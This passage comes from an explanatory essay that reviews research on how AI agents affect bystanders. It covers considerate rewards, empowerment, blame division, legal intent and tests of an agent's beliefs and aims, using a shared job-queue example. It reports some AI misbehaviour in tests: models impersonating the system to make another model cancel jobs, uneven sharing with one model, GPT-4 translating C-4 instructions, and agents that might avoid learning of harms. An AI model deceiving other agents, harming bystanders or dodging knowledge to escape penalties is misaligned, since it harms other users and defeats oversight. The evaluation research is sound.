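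*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that rewards the agent for what others can still do. It uses "options", which are skills or tasks that another agent can start only from certain states. For each option that someone could start from the final state, the acting agent earns a bonus multiplied by the probability that someone will try it. This weighting partly answers the complaint that counting options rewards useless ones, since a tool that B will never pick up adds nothing. The coefficient then sets how much of its own reward the agent will give up to keep an option open.

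### What the experiments showed

*Be Considerate* tested the idea in a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. When the first agent finished before the second arrived, it walked out with the key if its coefficient was 0 and returned the key if the coefficient was positive. With larger coefficients, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key by the next agent's entrance, though the next agent could have done this work itself with the same effort or less. The total reward was highest at an intermediate coefficient.

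In another test both agents were present at once, and the second followed a fixed routine. The first agent's behaviour changed at two values of α₂:

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

In the top row, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never finish, although the first has no reason to want this large loss. Returning the key would leave the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so a tiny positive weight on the second agent's outcome, anything above 1/90, is enough to prevent the loss. At weights above 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish with the key, giving up 8 so that the second gains 8.

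The method requires someone to supply the probabilities and value functions (or reward functions, when agents act at the same time), and the paper leaves open how to obtain realistic ones. An agent with the wrong value functions can do harm while being rewarded as if it were helping. Rewards also have no common scale, so a coefficient of 1 need not mean equal concern. Finally, the method assumes that others follow fixed policies, but people and learning agents would change their habits once they noticed that someone always returned the key.

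The agent receives the bonus or penalty for others' prospects only when it finishes, so an agent that expects a penalty may put off finishing forever. The paper proves that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount the future, and some policy is sure to finish from any starting point. Otherwise, the agent may still be able to avoid the penalty this way.

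### Bystanders to someone else's assistant

An assistant that serves one person will rarely know the goals of the strangers it also affects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure its effect on them without knowing those goals. They use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions someone takes over a number of steps and the state that follows, or roughly how much that person's choices affect what happens. For example, if A and B share a job queue, B's empowerment is high when B's submissions determine which jobs run, but zero when A has filled the queue and nothing B submits can run.

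An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a run is lower than it would have been with a baseline assistant, such as one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in gridworlds to maximise their user's empowerment by moving boxes that blocked the way. A bystander pursued its own goals in the same gridworld, but the assistant's objective did not take the bystander into account. Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts.

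The layouts alone do not explain these losses, because the rate of disempowerment changed greatly when the researchers kept the layouts the same and changed the assistant's objective. Greater capability did not always increase the losses, which suggests that a capable assistant with a suitable objective could help its user with less harm to others. The researchers also prove that a bystander ends up disempowered if the assistant helps the user in ways that harm the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This result is close to simple arithmetic, but it implies that a few favours to bystanders do not show that an assistant is harmless to them.

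The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how badly they fared, because the definition counts any decrease. Influence also differs from welfare. If an assistant did all of a bystander's errands, the bystander's own actions would have little effect, and the measure would record a loss even if the bystander was delighted. Still, the measure detects when a bystander can no longer bring about a state that remains reachable in the world, which reachability penalties miss.

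### Harms that arise only from joint behaviour

One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers. Testing each robot separately would not reveal this. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes a way to reduce such harms. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then uses an existing model of the side effects to compute a penalty for the robots' combined actions. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots, and they plan again.

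The division rests on counterfactuals. For each robot, the method asks how low the penalty could have been if that robot alone had been different in some way that it controls and that matters to the side effect. In the warehouse this means giving the robot a smaller shelf, while its position stays the same. Let R be the joint penalty, R* the largest possible penalty and Rᵢ the lowest penalty that changing robot i alone could have produced. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method computes

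bᵢ = ½ · (R* + R − Rᵢ)

and gives robot i the share R · bᵢ / Σb, where the sum runs over all the robots.

Suppose two robots incur the maximum penalty of 8. A smaller shelf for one robot would have reduced the penalty to 2, and a smaller shelf for the other would have reduced it only to 6. Their b values are 7 and 5, so they bear 4.67 and 3.33 of the penalty. The robot that could have reduced the penalty more bears more of it, as intended. But a robot whose alternatives would all have left the penalty at 8 still has a b of 4. If the other robot could have removed the penalty entirely, the robot that could not reduce it would still bear a third. That may be harmless in a training signal, but it would be strange to blame a robot for a penalty it could not have reduced.

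When a robot replans, it puts its own task first and uses its share of the penalty only to choose among plans that do the task well enough. Some side effects therefore remain even if every robot replans. The shares also describe only the original joint plan, and the robots may cause new side effects by changing their plans. The researchers trained a model on the shares to predict penalties in situations that had not come up, and one version also learned from the counterfactuals.

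They tested the method in three simulated settings: underwater robots collecting samples near coral, robots cooking near smelly rubbish bins, and the warehouse. It produced lower penalties than the alternatives in all three settings when half of the robots replanned. For 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

The researchers also ran two real wheeled robots through a delivery task, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. Robots that planned only for their own tasks caused side effects in 40.33% of states, compared with 10.33% for robots that learned from counterfactuals. An adaptation of the method from *Be Considerate* had the highest rate, at 46.83%. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the adaptation replaced the other agents' value functions with a share of the joint penalty.

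### Dividing a loss of 8

Suppose A and C both submit jobs to the cluster and B gets 0 instead of the 8 it would have had if both had stayed out. How much of the loss belongs to A depends on what each could have done alone:

| Who submits jobs | B's loss if it takes both | B's loss if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 8 |
| C only | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

The obvious method is to remove one agent and see what changes. If A and C are both needed to block B, removing either one saves B the whole loss of 8. The method therefore attributes 8 to each agent, for a total of 16, twice the actual loss. If either agent alone is enough to block B, removing one changes nothing, as when C stood ready to fill any room that A left. The method then attributes 0 to each agent, even though B still loses 8.

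The Shapley value, a standard tool for dividing joint costs and gains, avoids both results. An agent's share is the average amount it adds to the loss when it joins, taken over every order in which the agents could have joined. If the loss requires both agents, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 8. If either agent is enough to cause the loss, the first adds 8 and the second adds 0. Each agent joins first in one of the two possible orders, so its share is 4 in both cases, and the shares add up to 8.

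Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula also assigns each agent 4 in both cases if the maximum penalty is 8. The two methods give different results when there is an onlooker, D, that could neither cause nor prevent the loss. D's Shapley share is 0, but the blame formula would assign it 1.6 when both other agents are needed to cause the loss and 2.67 when either one is enough.

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) saw the same pattern with four simulated agents that all made the wrong move. When a correct move by any one of them would have been enough to prevent the loss, blaming each agent for what it could have prevented by itself made the total blame exceed the loss. When at least two had to move correctly, the same rule assigned no blame. Blame divided by Shapley value always added up to the loss.

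But Shapley shares can assign an agent more blame for acting better. In another test, one agent steered and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent did best when it accurately predicted how the first would steer, but its Shapley share was not lowest then. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in general if it also divides the whole loss, treats equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to agents that made no difference. Their alternative reduces the problem by leaving part of the loss unassigned. A developer who trains agents on their shares of blame should probably accept that gap, but someone dividing compensation needs the shares to add up to the whole loss.

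### What a share reveals about one agent

A's share of 4 is the same whether A overlooked B, noticed B and didn't care, or wanted B to fail. It is also the same whether or not A could have helped B. The removal figures of 8 and 0 are poor at dividing the loss, but they are better at showing what A could have changed. When it takes both agents to block B, A could have saved B the whole 8 by leaving. If A knew this and stayed for a small gain, B's welfare probably counts for little in its objective. When either agent is enough to block B, A's leaving would have helped B only if C left as well, so even a considerate A has no reason to go. Since a considerate agent and an indifferent one would both fill the queue, the loss is no evidence about which of them A is.

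Each agent's share of the blame also shrinks as the number of agents grows. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. No fisherman believes his own restraint would matter, so a measure based on individual choices gives each of them almost no blame.

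Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the group's blameworthiness, which is the amount by which coordination would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, reduced according to how difficult coordination would have been. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is extremely difficult and the group's blame is close to 0. If an easily arranged system of fines would have reduced the probability from 1 to 0.2, the group's blame is close to 0.8. They then use the Shapley value to divide this blame among the members. If the group's blame is 0.8, 100 identical fishermen would get 0.008 each and 50 would get 0.016 each, even though nobody in the smaller group behaved any worse.

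Even someone who did the right thing can receive a share of the blame. In another example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a bill fails because too few of a committee's seven members vote for it. One member who voted no has a blameworthiness of 0.073. Another, who held the same beliefs but could have switched her vote at a quarter of the cost, has 0.120. A member who voted yes still has 0.022, because she could have joined in pressuring the others. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite the philosopher Cooper, who doubted that collective responsibility can always be divided. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each.

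### When the group behaves as one agent

Sometimes it makes more sense to judge the group as a whole. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does, including after someone intervenes, by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. The members need not think of themselves as a group or share an objective.

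Their simplest example is a common design for learning systems in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is to get high scores from the critic, and the critic's is to predict the true reward accurately. Neither is maximising the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that maximises it. Someone who examined the objectives one at a time could wrongly conclude that the system was not pursuing the reward.

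A and C might be like this. One test is whether they would rearrange their jobs to keep B locked out if the operator enlarged the queue. If each just keeps submitting the same jobs as before, B's loss is a coincidental result of their separate habits. Similarly, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a collective agent in any interesting sense if its members' policies don't respond to changes in one another or in their surroundings, provided that the simplified model of the group keeps all the information on which the group acts.

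Collective agency is also a matter of degree. The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that pollution would never change, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided and by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9.3%. Even where the method reduced the error, a citizen could want clean air while their country voted as if it preferred pollution.

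## Establishing what the agent knew

Suppose again that A has filled the queue and B has lost 6 compared with sharing. A may never have checked whether anyone else was waiting, or it may have read the list of B's jobs a second earlier. B's loss is the same either way, so we can't tell from the loss what A knew. Criminal courts often face this problem, because the same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending partly on what the person who caused it knew.

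### Four levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adopted at least in part, has four levels of fault. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, compares them with English law and asks how they could apply to software. For the cluster, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | What must be true of the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
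| Negligence | It was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it | A never checked the queue, as any competent user would have |
| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and went ahead | A thought B might well be waiting and filled the queue anyway |
| Knowledge | It was practically certain that the harm would follow | A saw B's jobs and knew they could not run |
| Purpose | Causing the harm was its object | A filled the queue to keep B out |

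Purpose depends on why the agent acted, so it needs separate tests. Recklessness and knowledge both require that the agent foresaw the effect, and they differ mainly in how likely the agent thought it was.

The probability at which a risk becomes reckless depends on how severe the harm would be. As Ashton points out, a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Software also repeats its choices. An agent that takes an independent 0.5% risk a thousand times has a 99.3% chance of causing the harm at least once, so an evaluator should consider the combined risk over all the times the agent will act the same way.

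### Oblique intent

English lawyers say that a person has oblique intent when they foresee a side effect of their action as virtually certain, even if they do not want it. For example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Oblique intent can be enough for a murder conviction, and it corresponds roughly to the mental state that American law calls knowledge.

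Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives a formal version. Suppose an agent acts to achieve some aim. It obliquely intends a further effect if, by its own estimates, at least one of these holds:

P(effect | act) > C

P(effect | act, aim achieved) > C

C is a threshold that someone has to choose, and it should be close to 1 if the effect is to count as almost certain. The second condition covers unlikely effects. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, so the first condition fails. But they die whenever the man gets his money, so the second condition holds. It would hold even if the police had sold him a fake bomb, because only his own estimates matter.

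Similarly, A might request every machine in the cluster while believing there is a 98% chance that the scheduler will refuse. If A knows that a successful request would stop B from running, A obliquely intends to block B, even though it thinks this is unlikely.

The test is convenient because it doesn't refer to the agent's utility function, and its first condition doesn't even require identifying the aim. But the word "intent" can mislead because accounts define it differently. Bob burned his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire would also destroy Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car under Ward and colleagues' account, but he obliquely intended it under Ashton's. The two accounts agree about what Bob foresaw and what he was trying to achieve, so an evaluator can record the car's destruction as a foreseen side effect and let the courts decide whether to call it intended.

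The test also has a gap. Suppose A tries a shortcut that works half the time and wipes B's files whenever it fails. The probability of harm is 0.5 if A tries the shortcut and 0 if it works, so neither condition holds and A was at most reckless, however clearly it foresaw the danger.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), an English court held that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The law soon changed because this standard blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. For the higher levels of fault, courts now ask what the accused actually foresaw. Negligence still depends on what a reasonable person would have known. Recklessness combines both tests, since the accused must have been aware of the risk, but courts use an outside standard to decide whether taking it was unreasonable.

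Ashton argues that it should be easier to establish what outcomes the accused predicted when the accused is software. A judge in one murder trial told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, but an investigator with access to an algorithm can sometimes read its predictions directly. However, many systems trained by reinforcement learning choose actions without explicitly predicting what will follow, so there may be no prediction to read.

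Judging agents by their own beliefs could also reward inaccurate beliefs. If training penalised only the harms that an agent predicted, an agent that underestimated harm would be penalised less. Ashton thinks algorithms could conceivably exploit this. A standard based on what a competent agent would have believed removes this advantage, but it requires a definition of a competent agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests holding an agent built for a particular field, such as medicine, to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent in that field, but warns that this might leave specialised agents to companies that have fewer resources and build less safe ones. A standard that rises with the technology can also affect people. Ashton cites the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's argument that if human drivers had to meet the same standard as self-driving cars, improvements in the cars would eventually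 make ordinary human driving negligent.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes inferring what an agent could foresee from its training data and its ability to produce risk assessments. A language model has typically been trained on a lot of text about privacy law, for example, so on this view its developer should answer for the risks described there. This seems reasonable for developers, who had time to ask the model about those risks before releasing it. It is weaker evidence of what the agent knew when it acted, because a model that can explain why full queues harm other users may still have filled this queue without representing B at all.

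Courts may struggle to apply any such standard. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that judging whether an AI's outputs were reasonable takes expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack. It instead proposes a standard of care for developers, which includes keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct what happened.

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate the purposes of the judgement. We need to know what a competent agent would have foreseen to decide whether a developer should have released A, but we need to know what A itself believed to judge whether it cares about B, since an agent can't take account of a loss it doesn't expect.

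### Why choices alone do not reveal knowledge

It is tempting to work backwards from A's choice to its beliefs. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B has jobs in the queue, and let w be A's welfare weight, the value A places on one unit of B's payoff compared with one of its own. If B has no jobs, leaving room does nothing for B. The two options are then worth

Share: 9 + 6pw

Fill: 10

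to A, so A prefers to share only if 6pw is greater than 1, or

pw > 1/6

The agent's belief that B is present (p) and its concern for B (w) affect its choice only through their product, pw. An agent with w = 1 and p = 0.1 values B's payoff as highly as its own but thinks B is probably absent. An agent with w = 0.1 and p = 1 is sure that B is waiting but values B's payoff only a tenth as highly as its own. In both cases pw is 0.1, so both agents fill the queue.

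Changing how much A loses by sharing doesn't help. If A lost k instead of 1, both agents would share whenever k was below 0.6 and fill the queue whenever it was above, so an evaluator could measure the product exactly and still not know which agent was which.

Since p can't exceed 1, an A that shares for this reason must have a w above 1/6. A decision to fill the queue puts no upper limit on w, because A may have thought B was absent. So when we don't know what an agent believed, we can infer less about its concern for others from a harmful choice than from a kind one.

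Something similar happened in a test by Cassel and colleagues, in which one model filled a real job queue with six jobs and a second model could run nothing unless the first gave up some of them. On average, models gave up 9.9% of their jobs when the second model was Grok 4.3 and between 21% and 28% when it was one of the other four. The first model may often not have realised that Grok needed anything, because Grok asked for room in only 23% of runs, while the others asked in 86% to 100%. The difference therefore need not mean that the models disliked Grok.

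In another of their tests, Claude Opus 4.8 controlled the capacity of a shared test runner. It gave some to another Opus in 75% of sessions, but to Grok in only 15%. A lack of requests is unlikely to explain the difference, because whichever model Opus was paired with, the other agent asked for capacity in at least 16 of 20 sessions.

### Separating belief from concern

Telling both agents that B is waiting sets p = 1 for each, and their choices then differ. The agent with w = 1 values sharing at 15 and filling the queue at 10, so it shares. The agent with w = 0.1 values sharing at only 9.6, so it still fills the queue.

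This works only if A understands the message, so the evaluator should test comprehension first. The evaluator can ask how many jobs are waiting, whose they are and what will happen to them if A fills the queue. It is better to ask a separate copy of A, because asking these questions just before the choice could draw attention to B and change the result. Correct answers show that A can work out the consequences, but not that it did so when it acted.

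A must also believe the message. In the job-queue test, Cassel and colleagues found ten messages in which the waiting model impersonated the system to make the other model cancel its jobs, and the targets generally recognised the messages as fake. An agent with such experience might reasonably doubt B's claim to be waiting. The scheduler's status page is a better source, since B has no control over it.

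The evaluator can then do many fresh runs, telling A in some that B is waiting and in others that the queue is empty, while keeping everything else the same. The evaluator can learn more by giving A intermediate probabilities. An agent with w = 1 should start sharing once p passes 1/6, and an agent with w = 0.5 once p passes 1/3. If A fills the queue at every stated probability, including 1, either its w is below 1/6 or it isn't using the information.

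A control hazard helps to decide between these two explanations. It is a danger to A, described in the same way as the harm to B. For instance, the status page might sometimes show a warning that a full queue will crash A's own jobs. If A heeds that warning and ignores the one about B, it can evidently read the page and change its plan. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) used rocks as a control hazard for models driving tractors among animals.

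In the control, the hazard has to be worse for A than avoiding it. Otherwise, a competent agent will accept the hazard and appear not to have understood the warning. Passing the control shows only that A responds to warnings about its own losses. A could still misunderstand how a stalled job affects B, so the comprehension questions are still needed.

### When the agent avoids finding out

Some agents are ignorant because they didn't look. In law, wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning a fact that would incriminate you, and courts have sometimes treated it as equivalent to knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the idea to companies that rely on AI systems. A company is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a reliable process that would have revealed the truth. It is reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable,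 and negligent if it fails to take due care.

We can calculate how much looking is worth to an agent like A. Suppose A has w = 1 and p = 0.1, and a command would show whether B is waiting. Without looking, A fills the queue, which it values at 10. If it looks, it has a one-in-ten chance of finding B there and sharing, which it values at 15. Looking is therefore worth 0.1 × (15 − 10) = 0.5 to A, and A should run the command if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than that. If w is 0.1, A would fill the queue whatever it learned, so looking is worth nothing.

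If a command has no downside for A and A still ignores it, A probably either doesn't care about B or doesn't know what the command does. An evaluator can tell which by checking whether A uses the same command when its own jobs might be delayed.

An indifferent agent might not bother to look, but indifference doesn't explain why an agent would give something up to stay ignorant. An agent that only maximises its own payoff plus w times B's never gains by not knowing, because it can always disregard what it learns. If A takes a slower route to avoid seeing the list of waiting jobs, something else must matter to it, such as a penalty that applies only to harms it knew about.

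People do avoid learning whether their choices hurt others. Economists call this "moral wiggle room", a term from experiments by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). The experiments suggest that some people who seem fair act that way only when they can't avoid seeing whom their choices hurt. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) draws on this research to study AI models.

### Predicting beliefs and harm in new situations

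Even a long record of A's behaviour does not replace these tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even ideal records leave many questions about an agent unanswered. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises expected utility under that model. They also assume that the observer can see the utility the agent receives, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

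In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is in a certain range, the first treatment works for everyone and the second for half. Among the rest, each works for a third. The AI then has to treat people who take another drug that moves their blood pressure into that range. According to one causal model, the first treatment would work for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. According to another, the first would work for 40% and the second for 80%. Both models fit the old records perfectly, because nobody has seen what happens when a patient from outside the range is moved into it. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

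An observer can sometimes use the records to rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible, provided the observer knows what has been changed and to what value. If there are two options and neither affects how often the new condition arises, their formula implies that the observer can't rule out either one unless the condition already held in more than half of the observed cases. So if the new condition is the presence of another user, and the agent rarely met one while under observation, both options remain possible. Observing the agent in several environments, or having data from the new one, narrows the possibilities. An observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, can't rule out any choice.

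The same problem arises when inferring what an agent believes about its own conduct. Bellot and colleagues call an agent's decision fair if, under the agent's own model, the outcome would have had the same utility if the person had belonged to a different group. They prove that every record of behaviour is compatible both with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair and with it believing they are far from fair.

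They make the same claim about harm in their introduction, but their theorem leads to a less pessimistic conclusion. For outcomes that either succeed or fail, they measure harm against a default action, as Richens and colleagues do. The printed limits can't be right for this definition, because they imply certain harm when both actions always succeed. The definition instead implies that the harm is at least the default's success rate minus the chosen action's, or zero if that is negative. For both the gentle and the risky drug, that minimum is zero and the maximum is the 20% already found from recovery rates, so a grounded agent could believe any figure from zero to 20%.

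Success here means success by the agent's own measure of utility. The same limits apply to harm to B only if the agent has learned to predict B's outcomes.

All of this also depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded one. With the original assumptions, the first treatment's advantage in the AI's model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If the AI's notion agrees with the record at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the AI's notion relates to the record, the range is −1 to 1, and the records can't be used to tell which treatment the AI would prefer.

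## Testing whether the effect was aimed at

An evaluator can learn more about what A was aiming at by changing A's situation than by looking only at its past behaviour. Suppose A cancelled B's jobs, and the evaluator now arranges for B to be set back whether or not A cancels them. If A's aim was to set B back, it should no longer have a reason to cancel the jobs, but if it had some other reason, it should still cancel them.

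### The guarantee test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this idea into a definition. They assume an agent that maximises its expected utility, EU, given its own beliefs. Let a be the act it chose, a′ an alternative and O the outcome in question. In the simplest case, the agent intended to affect O if

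EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O set to whatever a would have made it)

In other words, once the alternative also delivers O, the agent has no reason left to prefer a.

For example, three versions of A each cancel B's jobs, which leaves B at −4. Each would get 10 from filling the queue instead. The first earns 12 because cancelling frees slots it can use, and its welfare weight w is 0. The second also has a w of 0, and it earns the usual 9 from cancelling plus a bonus of 3 whenever B's score is below zero, as in a contest that rewards knocking out a rival. The third earns only the usual 9, but its w is −0.5, so B's −4 adds 2, for a total of 11.

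Now the evaluator guarantees that B will end up at −4 even if A fills the queue:

| Role of B's loss | Value of cancelling | Value of filling | Value of filling with B at −4 anyway | A's choice under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect (extra slots) | 12 | 10 | 10 | Cancel |
| Means (bonus) | 12 | 10 | 13 | Fill |
| End (w = −0.5) | 11 | 10 | 12 | Fill |

Only the second and third agents switch, so only they aimed at B's loss. The evaluator can tell these two apart by removing the bonus. Cancelling is then worth 9 to the second agent, so it fills the queue instead, while the third still prefers cancelling by 11 to 10. An agent that stops cancelling when the bonus is removed may still be slightly spiteful, because without the bonus, cancelling beats filling only if w is below −0.25. An agent with a w of −0.1 would stop too.

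A test that guarantees B's loss hurts B. Ashton describes an earlier definition, by Kleiman-Weiner and others, under which the evaluator instead rules out the outcome and checks whether the agent's best plan changes. In the cluster, the evaluator could promise to make up any loss that would take B below 0. Cancelling would then be worth 12, 9 and 9 to the three agents, compared with 10 for filling, so the same two would switch to filling and B would be safe.

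### Acts with more than one reason

An agent can have several reasons for an action, each strong enough by itself. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he wants both of them dead. If only one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the simple test would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by guaranteeing several outcomes together. Louis intended each death because guaranteeing both would remove his reason to plant the bomb. They also require that no smaller set of outcomes would have the same effect, since otherwise any by-product could be added to the set and count as intended.

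Without this refinement, a spiteful A could escape detection whenever harming B also benefited A in another way. Suppose cancelling earns A 12 because it frees slots, and w is −0.5, so cancelling is worth 14. If the evaluator guarantees only B's loss, or only the free slots (so that filling also earns 12), filling is worth 12 and A keeps cancelling. If the evaluator guarantees both, filling is worth 14 and A has no reason left to cancel, so B's loss was one of its reasons. If w were 0, guaranteeing the free slots alone would be enough to remove A's reason to cancel.

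Whether an effect was aimed at also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. For A, the natural comparison is with filling the queue, because that is what it would otherwise have done.

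Ashton objects that the definition requires a utility for every combination of outcomes, including nonsensical ones. In his example, a man bombs an aircraft for the insurance, and applying the definition requires knowing how he would value a payout for a plane that never exploded. This is less of a problem in software, where an evaluator can often create such a combination and watch what the agent does.

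### From utilities to behaviour

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the guarantee only to find which variable an agent intends to affect. They then treat the best value the variable might have as the intended outcome. This works for a surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation. She intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the intended outcome is a cure, even if the patient dies.

Ward and colleagues show where this second step fails. In their example, a recommendation system chooses videos to keep a user watching but earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make anyone fall asleep, yet the definition implies that it intends the "watching" that happens during sleep and not the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce.

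Ward and colleagues instead guarantee particular outcomes, and only in the circumstances where the agent intended them. They prove that an agent can then intend only what its own decision causes, according to its own model of the world. For instance, if B's jobs sometimes crash by themselves, A does not intentionally cause B's loss from those crashes, however much A gains.

They also prove a rule that an engineer can check on a causal diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. In the first of the three cases, no arrow leads from B's score to A's utility. In the second, the bonus adds one. In the third, B's score is part of A's objective.

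Evaluators rarely know a system's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. The two versions give the same answer if the agent always finds the best policy after a change and breaks ties in favour of the alternative. For systems less like this agent, a change in behaviour reveals less about their aims.

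Some writers apply the definition to developers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an outcome intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. By that standard, whoever gave A the bonus may have aimed at B's loss too, or may only have wanted A to win contests.

### Learning agents

Ward and colleagues apply their test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They did not check combinations of outcomes, which would have been infeasible,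 so the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

This result also depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent includes its training process, as *Discovering Agents* proposes, it does adapt to where the coin is, because training with the coin elsewhere produced different behaviour. Similarly, if A has stopped learning and cancels jobs out of habit, the evaluator would have to retrain it with the guarantee in place to find out why it learned the habit.

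*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests another test for agents that learn which actions earn reward without predicting what those actions will do. Many of these agents estimate how much reward is still to come, and a drop in the estimate can serve as a sign of disappointment. An evaluator could let A cancel B's jobs, keep B's score at 0 and check whether A's estimate drops. Of the three agents above, an accurate estimate would stay at 12 for the first, fall from 12 to 9 for the second and fall from 11 to 9 for the third.

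### Language models

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call an emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 was trying to get the user to seek medical help when it gave its first answer.

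In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". The researchers had set both the end and the means, so identifying them was a useful check on the method. But these were individual exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond this way.

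In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this change in behaviour means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or naming it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.

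The extra sentence guaranteed the outcome and also drew attention to the explosive. A control could have separated these effects by naming C-4 without claiming that the user knew how to make it. A test of A needs a similar control. If one message says that B will end up at −4 whatever A does, the comparison message should mention the same loss without guaranteeing it, such as by saying that B will end up at −4 if A cancels its jobs.

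Evaluators must also decide what counts as a change in behaviour, since a language model can word the same decision in many ways. Ward and colleagues assumed that the policy had changed if the meaning of the reply had changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that comparing individual tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, is often inadequate for agents. They propose comparing high-level features of the agent's behaviour. For the heart attack question, a suitable feature would be whether the reply sends the user to a doctor. For A, it would be whether A issued the cancel command, which the log shows.

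### The loss itself or something close to it

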